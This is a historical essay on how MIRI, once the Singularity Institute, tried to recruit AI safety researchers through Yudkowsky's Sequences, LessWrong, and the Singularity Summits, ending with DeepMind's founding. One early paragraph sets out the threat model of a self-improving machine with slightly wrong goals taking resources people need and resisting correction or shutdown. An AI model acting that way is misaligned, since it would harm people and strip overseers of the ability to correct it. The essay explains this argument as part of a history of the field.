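# How early AI safety recruited its researchers: the Sequences, fiction and public talks

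## Why a small research field needed recruits

AI safety is research on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. One part of it, alignment, is research on making such systems pursue what people intend. In the early 2000s almost nobody did this work for a living. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013, wanted to change that. From about 2006 its people wrote essays on clear thinking and ran public conferences, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote a Harry Potter serial. They did this partly in the hope that some readers and listeners would go on to work on the problem. People still disagree about whether this indirect way of recruiting researchers worked.

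The reasons for going about it this way start with the institute's original purpose, which its founders largely reversed within about three years.

### What the Singularity Institute was for

Yudkowsky, then 20, incorporated the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on July 27, 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary chronology that draws on archived web pages and tax filings. The founders wanted to bring about the "Singularity", by which they meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. MIRI's January 2024 strategy update described the original goal as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

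Documents from the time complicate the story a little, because they show that the idea of a benevolent machine was there from the beginning. On the tax form for 2000, the founders gave their purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" ("Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for benevolent). The next year, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features that Yudkowsky thought would produce such a machine. His 2001 notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* added that the institute was starting to press the idea on other AI projects. The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because in 2001, as Yudkowsky later explained, he thought of Friendliness as something to include just to be sure and did not yet believe that leaving it out would end in catastrophe.

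His confidence went back to an argument from 1997, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the site Read the Sequences. Suppose nobody knows whether life has any meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so only the possibility that it has meaning can affect a choice between actions, and one may as well act as if it does. Humans had failed for some 2,500 years to work out what that meaning is, so he concluded that they should build a mind that could. His answer to anyone who objected that such a mind might kill everybody was that either killing everybody was the right thing to do, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

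The cancellation is harmless as algebra (he later pointed out that a value of 100 for every outcome would cancel just as well). The problem is his premise, which he says he never wrote down, that logic able to compel any mind is the same thing people mean by "right". It would follow that a superintelligence that discovered the right thing to do would have to do it. In another essay on Read the Sequences, he traced this belief to his own experience. He assumed that more intelligence would mean better ethics because he had used his intelligence to build his own.

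He dates the break to 2002, but warns that he no longer trusts his memory for the order of events or even the year. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, also on Read the Sequences, he recalls that he had been writing about how natural selection, which has no foresight, produced human intelligence, which does. He was also trying to write a science fiction story whose plot device was a mindless physical effect that forced a particular outcome and bent earlier events to fit. The device gave him a third example to compare with evolution and human thought. All three narrow the future to a small part of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. The concept doesn't specify which outcomes the process favors, so the same machinery could steer toward different ones just as competently if it were given a different ranking.

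Looking back at his 1997 design with this in mind, he concluded that it would have wiped out the human species. Roughly, it would have turned everything in reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. (Given how much of the later recruiting relied on fiction, it is a little odd that he got there by way of a short story he never finished.)

MIRI dates the resulting turn to alignment to 2000–2003 in the short history on its website, and to around 2003 in its 2024 update. By then "Friendly AI" had become its main task. The institute still meant to build a self-improving AI itself, but only after working out how to give it goals that would stay good for people.

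The institute's eventual case for worry began with the premise that humans run the planet because of their intelligence, and that there is no good reason to think the human brain is the limit of what is possible. A machine that was good at AI research could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same again, a process the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The result might be far more capable than any person, perhaps quite suddenly, and very good at achieving its goals. Its builders would have to give it decent goals, because intelligence alone would not, and human values are complicated enough that the builders would probably get something wrong. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw material and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so a machine with slightly wrong goals would have reason to take what people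 need to live and to resist correction. Its builders might not get a second try.

### Few people and no career path

If that argument is even roughly right, a great deal of work has to be done before anyone builds such a machine. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute was just Yudkowsky doing early research from 2000 to 2004. In May 2004 the new executive director, Emerson (2004), wrote in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, that two people, including Yudkowsky, were confirmed members of the team that was supposed to build the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability. Emerson was raising up to $10,000, plus matching gifts, to pay Yudkowsky what he called a "subsistence salary". The donations he listed for March and April came to $8,600 in single gifts, $7,000 of it from one man, plus $280 a month in recurring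 donations.

People outside the institute also worked on the subject, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had published on superintelligence since 1998. But the field stayed tiny for a long time. At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time staff, one of whom was a researcher.

AI safety could not easily hire people already working on AI, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) Yudkowsky blamed the culture among those who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They respected people who had working code, or at least a startup that would write some once it was funded, and anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" immediately lost status. People could claim to know how to build AGI or work on narrow AI because they didn't, but there was no recognized position for someone still trying to work out a safe design. One of the first comments on the essay jokingly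 demanded to see the code. Yudkowsky had reason to feel slighted, which may have affected his account, and the builders had their own arguments. One commenter, whom a reply addresses as Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, objected that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, which implied that safety was not a separate job to hire for. He also expected the safety problem to take longer to solve than building the first powerful AGI, so a careful team would be unlikely to finish first.

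Universities were not much better. Yudkowsky blamed incentives, because academic careers depend on publishing steadily and a frightening, confusing problem may not yield a paper for years. Another commenter on the same essay thought this was nonsense, and wrote that academics had ignored the institute because its methodology was misguided and too vague to be useful.

MIRI's later review gives that critic some support. In it, MIRI rated none of its main early publications on Friendly AI as describing an open problem as well as the 2013 papers did. Perhaps the most common complaint from the top researchers it wanted to work with was that the work was not formal enough, or took more effort to understand than they were willing to make. An organization has little reason to invent such a complaint about itself, so I would not put much weight on academic timidity alone. Both explanations can be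 true. A doctoral student cannot easily write a thesis on a problem that nobody has stated yet, and few academics stood to gain by stating it.

### Indirect and direct recruitment

Emerson's bulletin is an example of direct recruitment, which means presenting the research problem itself to people able to work on it, such as through a job notice, paper, workshop or grant. He called the search for developers a top priority, but he was looking for "Singularitarians with software engineering and cognitive science expertise". There cannot have been many people in 2004 who were already committed to bringing about the Singularity and also had those rare technical skills.

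Yudkowsky's late 2002 funding appeal, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, listed "building a Singularity movement" among the first steps within reach. In April 2003, according to Timelines, he told SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent AI and related subjects, that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to draw their attention with a book on rationality. The essays he wrote from 2006 to 2009 appear to have grown out of that plan. This is indirect recruitment, which attracts people through general reasoning, stories or futurist talks in the hope that some will go on to work on AI risk.

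Eliezer Yudkowsky chose to write about rationality mostly because of how he understood his own mistake. He wrote that he had been skilled at refuting other people's arguments but had never examined his own as severely. He compared his later essays to a letter he wished he could have sent to his younger self. If a clever and well-meaning person can go wrong in that way, telling more clever people about AI may only lead more of them to rush to build it, unless they learn to reason first. By his own account, he had also spent several years trying to get people involved directly, with little success.

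For the indirect method to produce a researcher, someone has to get through five steps:

1. **Meet a text or talk.** The person finds an essay, a story or a conference, often for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.
2. **Stay.** They keep reading or come back the next year, and perhaps get to know other people who do.
3. **Accept the argument.** They come to believe that advanced AI could be disastrous and that work done now could help. Plenty of people can enjoy the essays and never get this far.
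4. **Acquire the skills.** Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, had to study several textbooks from its list of recommended courses before he could attend a research workshop in 2013.
5. **Find a post.** Somebody has to pay them to do the work.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten gets through each step after the first. Then 100,000 readers become 10,000 regulars, of whom 1,000 accept the argument, 100 learn the mathematics and 10 find work. Doubling the share who get through any one step doubles the final number, unless money limits hiring. If there are funds for only two researchers, a third qualified applicant doesn't increase the number hired. Some people also leave along the way to become donors or organizers, or to take jobs making AI more powerful.

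Direct recruitment skips most of this by starting with people who already have the skills. The recruiter then has only to interest them in the problem and pay them. The two methods differ on whether recruits must also accept the argument for AI risk. MIRI took a middle position when it turned from outreach to mathematics in 2013. It held that much of the research could pass as ordinary open problems in logic or computer science, and that people with no interest in AI risk could do it. But it also said that the people who had contributed by far the most new progress were those who thought about the problems with Friendly AI in mind. If so, accepting the argument helps qualify someone for the work, which favors the slower route. A skeptic could answer that MIRI itself judged what counted as progress.

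### Why counting recruits is not enough

A recruitment channel's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its recruits did and what they would have done without it. Suppose 20 working researchers say the same essay brought them into the field, but 15 of them would have found the field anyway, through a friend, a book or the news. The essay then added five researchers. It might also have brought the other 15 in a few years sooner, which would help a field this small, though less than 15 extra careers would.

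MIRI's 2013 workshops show how much this can matter. MIRI received 227 serious applications between June and December and judged 60 of the applicants promising, 23 of whom attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. The rest were already connected to MIRI, and some of them might have ended up collaborating with it without an open call for applications.

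It is also hard to measure each channel's influence when several share the credit. A person who read the essays, then attended a conference, then met a researcher there may sincerely name all three, and adding up the totals for each channel would count that person three times. Any one of the three might also have been enough, in which case the person would still have joined if one had been missing, but not if all three had been.

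Surveys of working researchers are also subject to survivorship bias, because they leave out people who quit the field or were put off joining it. If an essay brought in ten researchers and convinced fifty capable scientists that the whole subject was cranky, a survey would find ten grateful readers and no complaints. A survey could also understate the essays' influence, since it might not reach someone who read them and then did useful work under another name, perhaps in a university department. Finding out which error is larger would require questioning people who read a little and went elsewhere, and they are much harder to find than those who stayed.

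## The Sequences and LessWrong, 2006 to 2009

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, became the main writers for a new group blog called Overcoming Bias, according to the EA Forum. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for about two years. His essays are now called the Sequences because he grouped many of them by theme into series to be read in order. They were also a recruiting effort for the Singularity Institute, though a newcomer could read many of them without learning this.

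Tom Chivers, a journalist who has written a book about the community that grew up around the Sequences, put the series at a million words in a piece for UnHerd, and the edited e-book at about 600,000. The e-book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), contains 333 of the essays, averaging about 1,800 words each. At 250 words a minute, an average essay takes about seven minutes to read and the book takes 40 hours. One advantage of a blog was that readers could start without committing to all 40 hours. But anyone who got to the end had shown a lot of patience with abstract argument, and the institute needed people like that.

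The e-book's editor, Rob Bensinger, sorted the essays into twenty-six sequences and six larger parts. The parts cover, in order, belief and evidence, changing one's mind, evolution and minds, physical reality, human values, and how people can get better at reasoning together. The first readers did not have this structure. Zahra (2009), in *Overcoming Bias Summaries*, tried to summarize each post in a sentence. His first three entries describe rationality as a skill to train, truth as both useful and satisfying, and biases as obstacles to truth, and they do not mention AI.

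Later, Yudkowsky ordered his posts by what he thought he had to explain next. Chivers says that Yudkowsky wanted to write a fairly minor post that used an analogy with AI utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how much an agent wants them). He felt that readers needed a few other ideas first, and those ideas needed others. He spent about a month writing two dozen posts on natural selection before he wrote the one he had planned.

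### How the lessons prepare the argument

In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky explained why he had started so far back. He said that saving the world through AI research could not compete with a charity for cute kittens with rare diseases unless the audience knew about things like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for a few victims as for a great many. His 2007 essay on the subject describes a study in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A reader who accepts this lesson will stop judging how much is at stake by how strongly they feel, which matters when they are asked to consider the claim that AI could kill everyone.

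The essays on evidence rely on probability theory. Let H be some claim and E an observation that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E),

where P(H|E) means the probability of the claim once the observation has been made. In words, your confidence today has to equal the average of what it will be tomorrow, weighted by how likely each result is. Say you are 50% sure of a claim and 90% sure of seeing something that would raise your confidence slightly, to 55%. The equation then forces your confidence down to 5% if you don't see it, because 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Nobody can coherently expect every possible result to support what they already believe.

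Yudkowsky's own 1997 argument for building a superintelligence failed this test, because nothing the machine did, not even killing everyone, could have counted against the argument.

Asked in the same interview to name the one most important concept, he chose the difference between rationality and rationalization. He illustrated it with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and various signs that hint at which. An honest investigator looks at the signs and then names a box. Someone hired to sell the second box starts from "the diamond is in the second box" and collects whatever signs favor it. His list may be perfectly accurate, but his conclusion tells you nothing, because he would have written the same one wherever the diamond was. (A reader could fairly turn this on an author who wants recruits and chooses which arguments to show them.)

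Some of the psychology in the essays has aged badly. Soon after Yudkowsky finished them, researchers failed to reproduce many well-known results of the kind he had relied on. One longtime reader, who later wrote a history of the movement, called some of the essays' claims about rationality and AI "hilariously false". These problems weaken the case about AI less than one might expect, because it depends mainly on evolution and on what a goal is, and very little on psychology experiments.

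### Four essays, from beetles to the future

The path from evolution to AI can be followed through four essays that Yudkowsky wrote between November 2007 and January 2009.

*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* starts with a mistake made by biologists. Before the 1960s, some of them expected predators to evolve to have fewer young when prey was scarce, because a group that showed restraint would not starve. That is what a sensible person would arrange. In the 1970s, Michael Wade tested a similar idea by breeding flour beetles and repeatedly choosing the groups with the smallest populations to found the next generation. The adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than restraining their breeding. This kept the population down, which was all that Wade had selected for.

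Yudkowsky argued that the biologists had asked what a mindless process would do, but had searched for the answer among solutions they themselves would find decent. He expected people to make the same mistake with an AI. A machine told to reduce suffering, for example, would also look for whatever met the target, and nothing would make it skip the solutions its builders had found too horrible to think of.

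*Thou Art Godshatter* explains where human values came from. Natural selection favors genes that make more copies of themselves, but for nearly all of history no animal could have understood that goal. Instead, animals evolved many separate desires, for sweet food, sex, friends, status, children and play, which happened to lead to more descendants in the places where our ancestors lived. People now use contraception because they want sex and companionship for their own sake and never wanted copies of their genes. Human values are therefore many and come from one particular history, so there is no reason to expect a machine with a different history to share them.

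Nothing about intelligence forces a very intelligent machine to work out human values and adopt them. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a blogger's summary of this part of the book, explains that the utility function of an ideal reasoner can range over anything, including art, science and love. It could also concern something that no person would care about.

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky also considers only minds whose complete description fits into a trillion bits, and counts about 2 to the trillionth power such descriptions. He argues that a claim that *all* these minds would be kind, or would see the same moral truths, has that many chances to be wrong, while a claim that *some* mind would do a given thing has that many chances to be right. In the 2011 interview he compared all human minds to a tiny dot in an enormous space, and complained that people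 who ask what "AIs" will do imagine a foreign tribe whose members are all alike.

This is probably the weakest step in the argument. The size of the space shows that a dangerous mind is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one, because engineers don't pick designs at random. They might stay close to the human dot on purpose, or because they have only human examples to work from. Yudkowsky can answer that engineers need a target to stay close, and that nobody yet knew how to specify one. That is a good reason to do research, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

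In *Value Is Fragile*, posted on January 29, 2009, Yudkowsky argues that getting most human values into a machine may not secure most of what is good. His example is a machine that has every human value except the wish for variety. It might find the single best experience and repeat it for as long as the universe lasts, a future almost anyone would call a waste. He compares this to dialing a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted.

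Together, the four essays present the part of the institute's case for worry that concerns goals. They barely address whether any one machine would become powerful enough to make its mistakes irreversible, the point on which Yudkowsky's co-blogger disagreed with him.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

In November and December 2008 the two men argued the point out on Overcoming Bias. riceissa, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, lists about twenty posts from Yudkowsky's side in under four weeks, with titles such as "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff". MIRI later published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for the moment when a machine's ability shoots up.)

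Yudkowsky argued that an AI doing AI research would create a feedback loop because it would be improving the researcher itself. Human inventions have made further invention easier, but inventors' brains have stayed much the same. If each unit of improvement in an AI made possible another half unit, the total would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2. If each unit made possible another 1.1 units, the total would grow without limit. He thought a steady pace in between would take a coincidence, so progress would either stall or keep accelerating. If it kept accelerating, one project might go from obscurity to overwhelming power before anyone else caught up.

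Hanson agreed that AI would one day transform the economy, perhaps very quickly, but he doubted that the gains would stay with one group. Growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and no small group had kept the advantage either time, because ideas spread and groups gain by trading. He thought an intelligent system would depend more on a large stock of specific knowledge than on a few brilliant insights about its design, and that no single team could build up that stock alone. He also objected to Yudkowsky's method, because economists had tested their concepts of growth against a lot of history, while Yudkowsky was reasoning from his own untested concepts.

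Neither persuaded the other. Near the end of the debate, Hanson wrote that he could not find much of a core to the argument for a sudden local takeoff. Yudkowsky was still arguing his side in October 2017, in a post on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

Hanson was a hard person for the blog to persuade, because he had his own theory and a professional reputation attached to it. But hardly anyone can have been better prepared to follow the argument. He had shared the blog with Yudkowsky for two years, and he was an expert on disagreement. Robert Aumann had proved in 1976 that two perfect reasoners who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing, and Hanson had published on what this implies for everybody else. By December, Hanson and Yudkowsky were writing posts about why they still disagreed. Hanson's case shows that a person can care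 about bias and evidence as much as anyone on the blog and still reject a central part of the argument for working on AI risk, though one opponent's reaction doesn't show how an undecided student would respond.

### LessWrong and the ban on AI

By early 2009 Yudkowsky thought the argument about AI had taken up too much of the blog. In a February 9 post called "...And Say No More Of It", he imposed a moratorium on the subject so that the discussion could return to rationality.

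LessWrong's first posts date from late February 2009, and on March 5 Yudkowsky announced that members could post too, which may be why accounts differ on whether it was founded in February or March. He moved his old essays over as the first content. The important difference from Overcoming Bias was that readers could write for one another, vote on one another's work and advertise local meetings. Overcoming Bias readers had already met in San Jose and Boston in late 2008, and by October 2009 LessWrong had a meetup in Waterloo, Ontario. Readers who made friends through the site had a reason to keep coming back even if the next essay wasn't good.

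He carried the ban over to LessWrong. *Topic that must not be named*, a page on the site's old wiki, records that it covered the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AGI) and lasted until the end of April 2009. Members called these topics "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and sometimes called his employer "The Institute that Must Not be Named". Some found the rule annoying. One complained that they could not mention AGI in a reply even when it was highly relevant, and suggested letting readers hide topics that bored them.

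Yudkowsky announced the ban and its end date in public, which counts against the suspicion that he was hiding the subject from potential recruits until they had settled in. He always meant the ban to be temporary. That July he posted "The Strangest Thing An AI Could Tell You", and in September he advertised a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. The site was still less than a year old in December, when he asked readers to give to the Singularity Institute.

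### What Yudkowsky said the essays were for

The clearest statement of purpose from the time is *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, which belonged to a series on building rationalist communities, *The Craft and the Community*, that he wrote in March and April 2009. He called it a "not-so-hidden agenda" of LessWrong that many causes gain when people reason better, because it takes a little more rationality than usual to see their case. His institute was an extreme example. After years of getting bogged down, he wrote, he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". In plainer words, he stopped looking for supporters and started trying to produce the kind of person who might become one. (The text now online calls the institute MIRI, so somebody has revised it since.)

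He expected some of the people he taught to leave and campaign for atheism or legal marijuana, which he thought was fine as long as those movements also taught reasoning and sent a few people to his cause. He also had a practical reason not to push his own cause. An incoming president of another organization had told him that "This is the best thing you can do" had worked badly as a message, while the X-Prize Foundation did very well by telling rich people "Here is a cool thing you can do." Claiming to be the best invites comparison with every other good cause and requires much stronger proof. So he advised people to keep quiet about their own cause in most settings, even if it was "the best cause ever".

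This is good evidence that recruitment was one of Yudkowsky's purposes, and that he was prepared to be patient about it. It also fits his 2003 plan for a book on rationality. But it doesn't show that AI was the only purpose. According to a summary shared by MinibearRex (2013), who reposted the old essays for a new round of discussion, Yudkowsky said in an essay of February 7, 2009 that he was driven by a future much better than the present, not by Friendly AI in itself.

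Yudkowsky's later statements differ in emphasis. In the 2011 interview, he tied the essays closely to AI, describing them as the basics people needed before they could follow the advanced arguments. In the 2015 preface to *Rationality*, he said he had wanted to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems" and to pass on a way of thinking that schools don't teach. He didn't mention AI risk there, but the omission may mean very little, since a preface is meant to welcome readers. Where the accounts differ, the 2009 account deserves more weight because he wrote it while he was doing the work and before he knew how it would turn out.

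In the preface, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought his largest mistake was not realizing that the hard part of learning this way of thinking is practicing it. His second-largest was choosing grand, abstract problems as examples when he could have helped people with everyday life. Both mistakes made the essays worse as training, but the second may have made them better for recruiting, because people who enjoy grand, abstract problems are better prospects for AI safety than people who want help with everyday problems.

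### Readers who came through the essays

Yudkowsky said in a 2011 interview that since he had started explaining the basics, the institute had been growing faster and attracting "more interesting people". He was in a position to know who turned up, but he could not easily know whether his explanations were the reason, since the institute was also running public conferences in those years.

A remark by a LessWrong member is more convincing, partly because it is modest. While arguing that the site was the wrong place for people to present their ideas on Friendly AI, the member conceded that "a few of us" had become interested in the singularity through an interest in rationality. Someone who wants less talk of AI has no motive to exaggerate how many people the essays had won over to it. So some people had taken this route by then, at least as far as becoming interested.

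LessWrong supplied the institute with a leader. Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run a blog about atheism, wrote on the site under the username "Lukeprog". In August 2011 Yudkowsky asked its readers to help pay Muehlhauser's salary in a post headed "Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI" (the institute's initials), and Muehlhauser became executive director later that year. His case doesn't show that the essays produced a researcher, because an executive director's main job is to run the organization.

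The essays could also bring in money. When Yudkowsky announced the ban on AI talk in *And say no more of it*, one reader replied that Yudkowsky needed to recruit only one billionaire, or someone who would become one. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has credited Yudkowsky's writing with drawing him to the subject, and he became one of the field's largest donors. One such reader could pay for many researchers who had never seen the blog, and a count of researchers who had read the essays would not include them.

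Other readers got a lot from the essays without going into AI. One reader active in university effective altruism groups first read them while doubting a religion that was still a large part of their identity. They found that the essays made it easier to admit a mistake and move on.

The same reader later ran an introductory course on effective altruism and urged newcomers to read the essays too. This is evidence that the essays had a lasting effect on the reader's thinking and that the two movements were linked, but not that the reader became a researcher.

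Another reader was very impressed by the philosophy in the essays as a teenager and later studied the subject. They came to think that Yudkowsky had rarely engaged with the stronger criticisms of his favorite theories, and that he had given new names to old positions, such as "Requiredism" for what philosophers call compatibilism (the view that free will can exist in a world governed by physical law). They now reject several of his central beliefs. A survey of AI safety researchers would not reach this person, and no one knows how many other readers of the essays reached similar conclusions.

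One LessWrong member proposed a test of what the site was teaching. If it made few people more successful in ordinary life but persuaded many to support Friendly AI, there would be reason to suspect it was teaching something other than rationality. The first part seems to be true. Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, pointed out in 2009 that the essays had not made their readers noticeably more successful. The test is a little unfair, since a person can reason better about rare and distant dangers without earning any more. Still, the lack of practical benefit is a problem for anyone who treats the number of converts as a sign that the argument is sound.

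Defenders of the Sequences have supplied some evidence that people could find their way to alignment without reading the essays first. Years later, one defender still called them by far the best long thing to read for somebody starting on alignment, and complained that most of his conversations with people who had arrived in the previous five years consisted of summarizing the essays to them.

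## Singularity Summits and visiting fellows, 2006 to 2012

While Yudkowsky was writing his essays, his employer, the Singularity Institute, also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference held every year from 2006 to 2012 for anyone curious about where technology was going. Tyler Emerson, the director who had advertised for programmers in the 2004 bulletin, founded it with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, and Peter Thiel, an investor and one of the institute's main donors. The first Summit took place at Stanford University and the next two in San Francisco and San Jose. From 2009 it alternated between New York and San Francisco, until the institute sold it after the 2012 event.

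The press release for the third Summit, which Yudkowsky posted in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), gave the purpose as building "a visionary community" to discuss and act on long-term issues that might transform the world. This stated purpose doesn't mention AI, and someone could have bought a ticket without knowing that the host thought AI might kill everyone.

### Who paid and who came

Yudkowsky admitted in the same post that the earlier Summits had been successful with the media but not at raising funds. A commenter who seems to have known the accounts wrote that the institute and its sponsors paid the full $110,000 cost of the Stanford event, and that ticket sales in 2007 brought in only $50,000. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's examination of the institute's tax filings, puts the cost of the 2007 Summit at $101,577 but reports that admission was free until 2008. The filings list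 Summit income for 2007, though, so some people probably paid that year. In 2008, Thiel and others promised to give the institute two dollars for every dollar spent on registration.

The Summit first made a surplus in 2010. In February 2011, the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky that the Summit was slightly revenue-positive (Karnofsky, 2011). Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year in total, so a conference of this size would have been a serious expense if it hadn't paid for itself.

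Attendance is harder to establish. The reader who went through the tax filings took estimates from them and reported that the 2010 Summit was supposedly the largest up to then. The same reader claimed that the recordings had hundreds of thousands of online viewers. That figure is weak evidence of recruitment, because someone who clicks on a video about aging has taken only the first of the five steps toward becoming a researcher.

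### Brains, aging and a little AI risk

The announced speakers for the 2008 summit included Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of AI; the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge; the head of the X Prize Foundation; and Intel's chief technology officer, who expected the gap between humans and machines to close by 2050. They were established figures, but most had no connection with research on Friendly AI.

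The 2009 Singularity Summit had more than twenty talks. The institute's list of its achievements that year, reproduced in *SIAI*, includes four given by its own people. Anna Salamon, a staff researcher, gave "Shaping the Intelligence Explosion" and a second talk that roughly calculated the value of knowing what matters. Yudkowsky spoke on "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research, spoke on "Beneficial Artificial General Intelligence", which he proposed to reach through virtual pets and robot children. A few months later, in a comment on Salamon's LessWrong post *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel was not working on the Friendly AI problem at all. By that standard, only the other three talks dealt with the danger, and of their titles only "Shaping the Intelligence Explosion" mentions AI or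 an intelligence explosion.

Thiel, who helped pay for the conference, had nearly the opposite worry. He told the 2009 audience that he most feared the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline (Hodson 2019, *DeepMind and Google*, in the magazine *1843*).

The 2010 titles that Hodson lists include "AI against Aging", "Replacing Our Bodies" and "Modifying the Boundary between Life and Death". One volunteer who helped to prepare that Summit called it a grab bag of lectures for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. His favorite speakers were James Randi, a magician who exposed fake psychics, and an emergency doctor who was trying to revive patients after their hearts had stopped. Neither had much to do with AI. (He enjoyed himself a great deal, which is presumably what an organizer wants.)

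The institute had reasons to invite people who did not share its worries. Its staff told Karnofsky that "evangelism" was one of their main activities, meaning that they tried to interest more people and prepare for a future Friendly AI team. A conference on AI risk alone would have attracted the few people already worried about it. Someone who came to hear about living longer might stay for Salamon's talk and speak with her afterward.

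*SIAI* adds a subtler argument, based on Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock", which ranks ideas by how far they are from what people are used to. Yudkowsky warned that ideas one level beyond the familiar produce enthusiasm, ideas three levels beyond frighten people, and ideas four levels beyond "can get you burned at the stake". If respectable speakers discuss strange ideas in public and journalists report it calmly, the ideas become less strange. An expert who has privately worried about AI but fears looking foolish may then be willing to work on it. This account of how a mixed program could help is sensible but very hard to check, because the expert might never mention the conference.

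The same mixture made it hard to tell what a famous speaker's presence meant. Karnofsky told the institute's staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with it, for instance by speaking at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. In reply, the staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none.

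The Summit could attract people who doubted the institute. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) published a post whose author doubted that giving to the institute would accomplish much, but planned to attend that summer's Summit and encouraged readers to do the same. The author already believed that AI carried enormous risks, so that belief can't be credited to the Summit. In February 2011, Karnofsky also agreed with the institute about the danger, but wasn't convinced that it had the right team or approach. He wanted to see publications, patents or other achievements that outsiders would recognize, and more talks about longevity would not provide those.

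### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

The best-known consequence of the Summits is the company DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer who had recently studied neuroscience, spoke at the San Francisco Summit in August 2010. So did Shane Legg, whom he had met at University College London. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman that November, and Thiel became its main early investor.

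In Hodson's account, the lecture was an excuse for Hassabis, who had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel. His talk was about building AGI by studying how the brain processes information, and its first slide carried the DeepMind logo, the first public mention of the company. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis refused to be interviewed.

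Mallaby (2026) had far better access for *The Infinity Machine*, his biography of Hassabis. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm, gives Legg a larger part in its account of the book. Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both of them to Thiel. *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (Business Insider, 2023) adds a scene taken from the *New York Times*. At a party at Thiel's home, Hassabis got his attention by talking about chess. He said the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same nominal value.

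These stories are fairly consistent with each other. Hassabis could have been seeking an invitation for a year while Legg supplied the contacts, and the Summit brought them to the same city as Thiel, who then heard the pitch at his home. Some retellings also include Tallinn among the original backers. He corrected this in a reply to the LessWrong post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, explaining that his fund missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

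Hassabis arrived at the Summit with a name, a logo and a research plan for DeepMind, so the idea for the company did not come from the Summit. The Summit did not recruit the founders to the subject either. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same biography, reports that Hassabis was never part of "the Singularity crowd". Legg was, but he had come to the subject through AI research. He had popularized the term AGI and finished a doctorate on machine superintelligence in 2008 under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of idealized intelligent agents. According to the Millicosm review, he was a believer long before he met Hassabis.

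The Summit provided an introduction to Thiel, which might have happened without a conference. Legg knew Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky knew Thiel, and one of them could have written an email. But Thiel could have ignored an email more easily than a guest in his living room, and Hassabis is unlikely to have spent a year seeking an invitation if there had been an easy alternative. Still, the institute's circle seems more likely to have been essential than the Summit itself.

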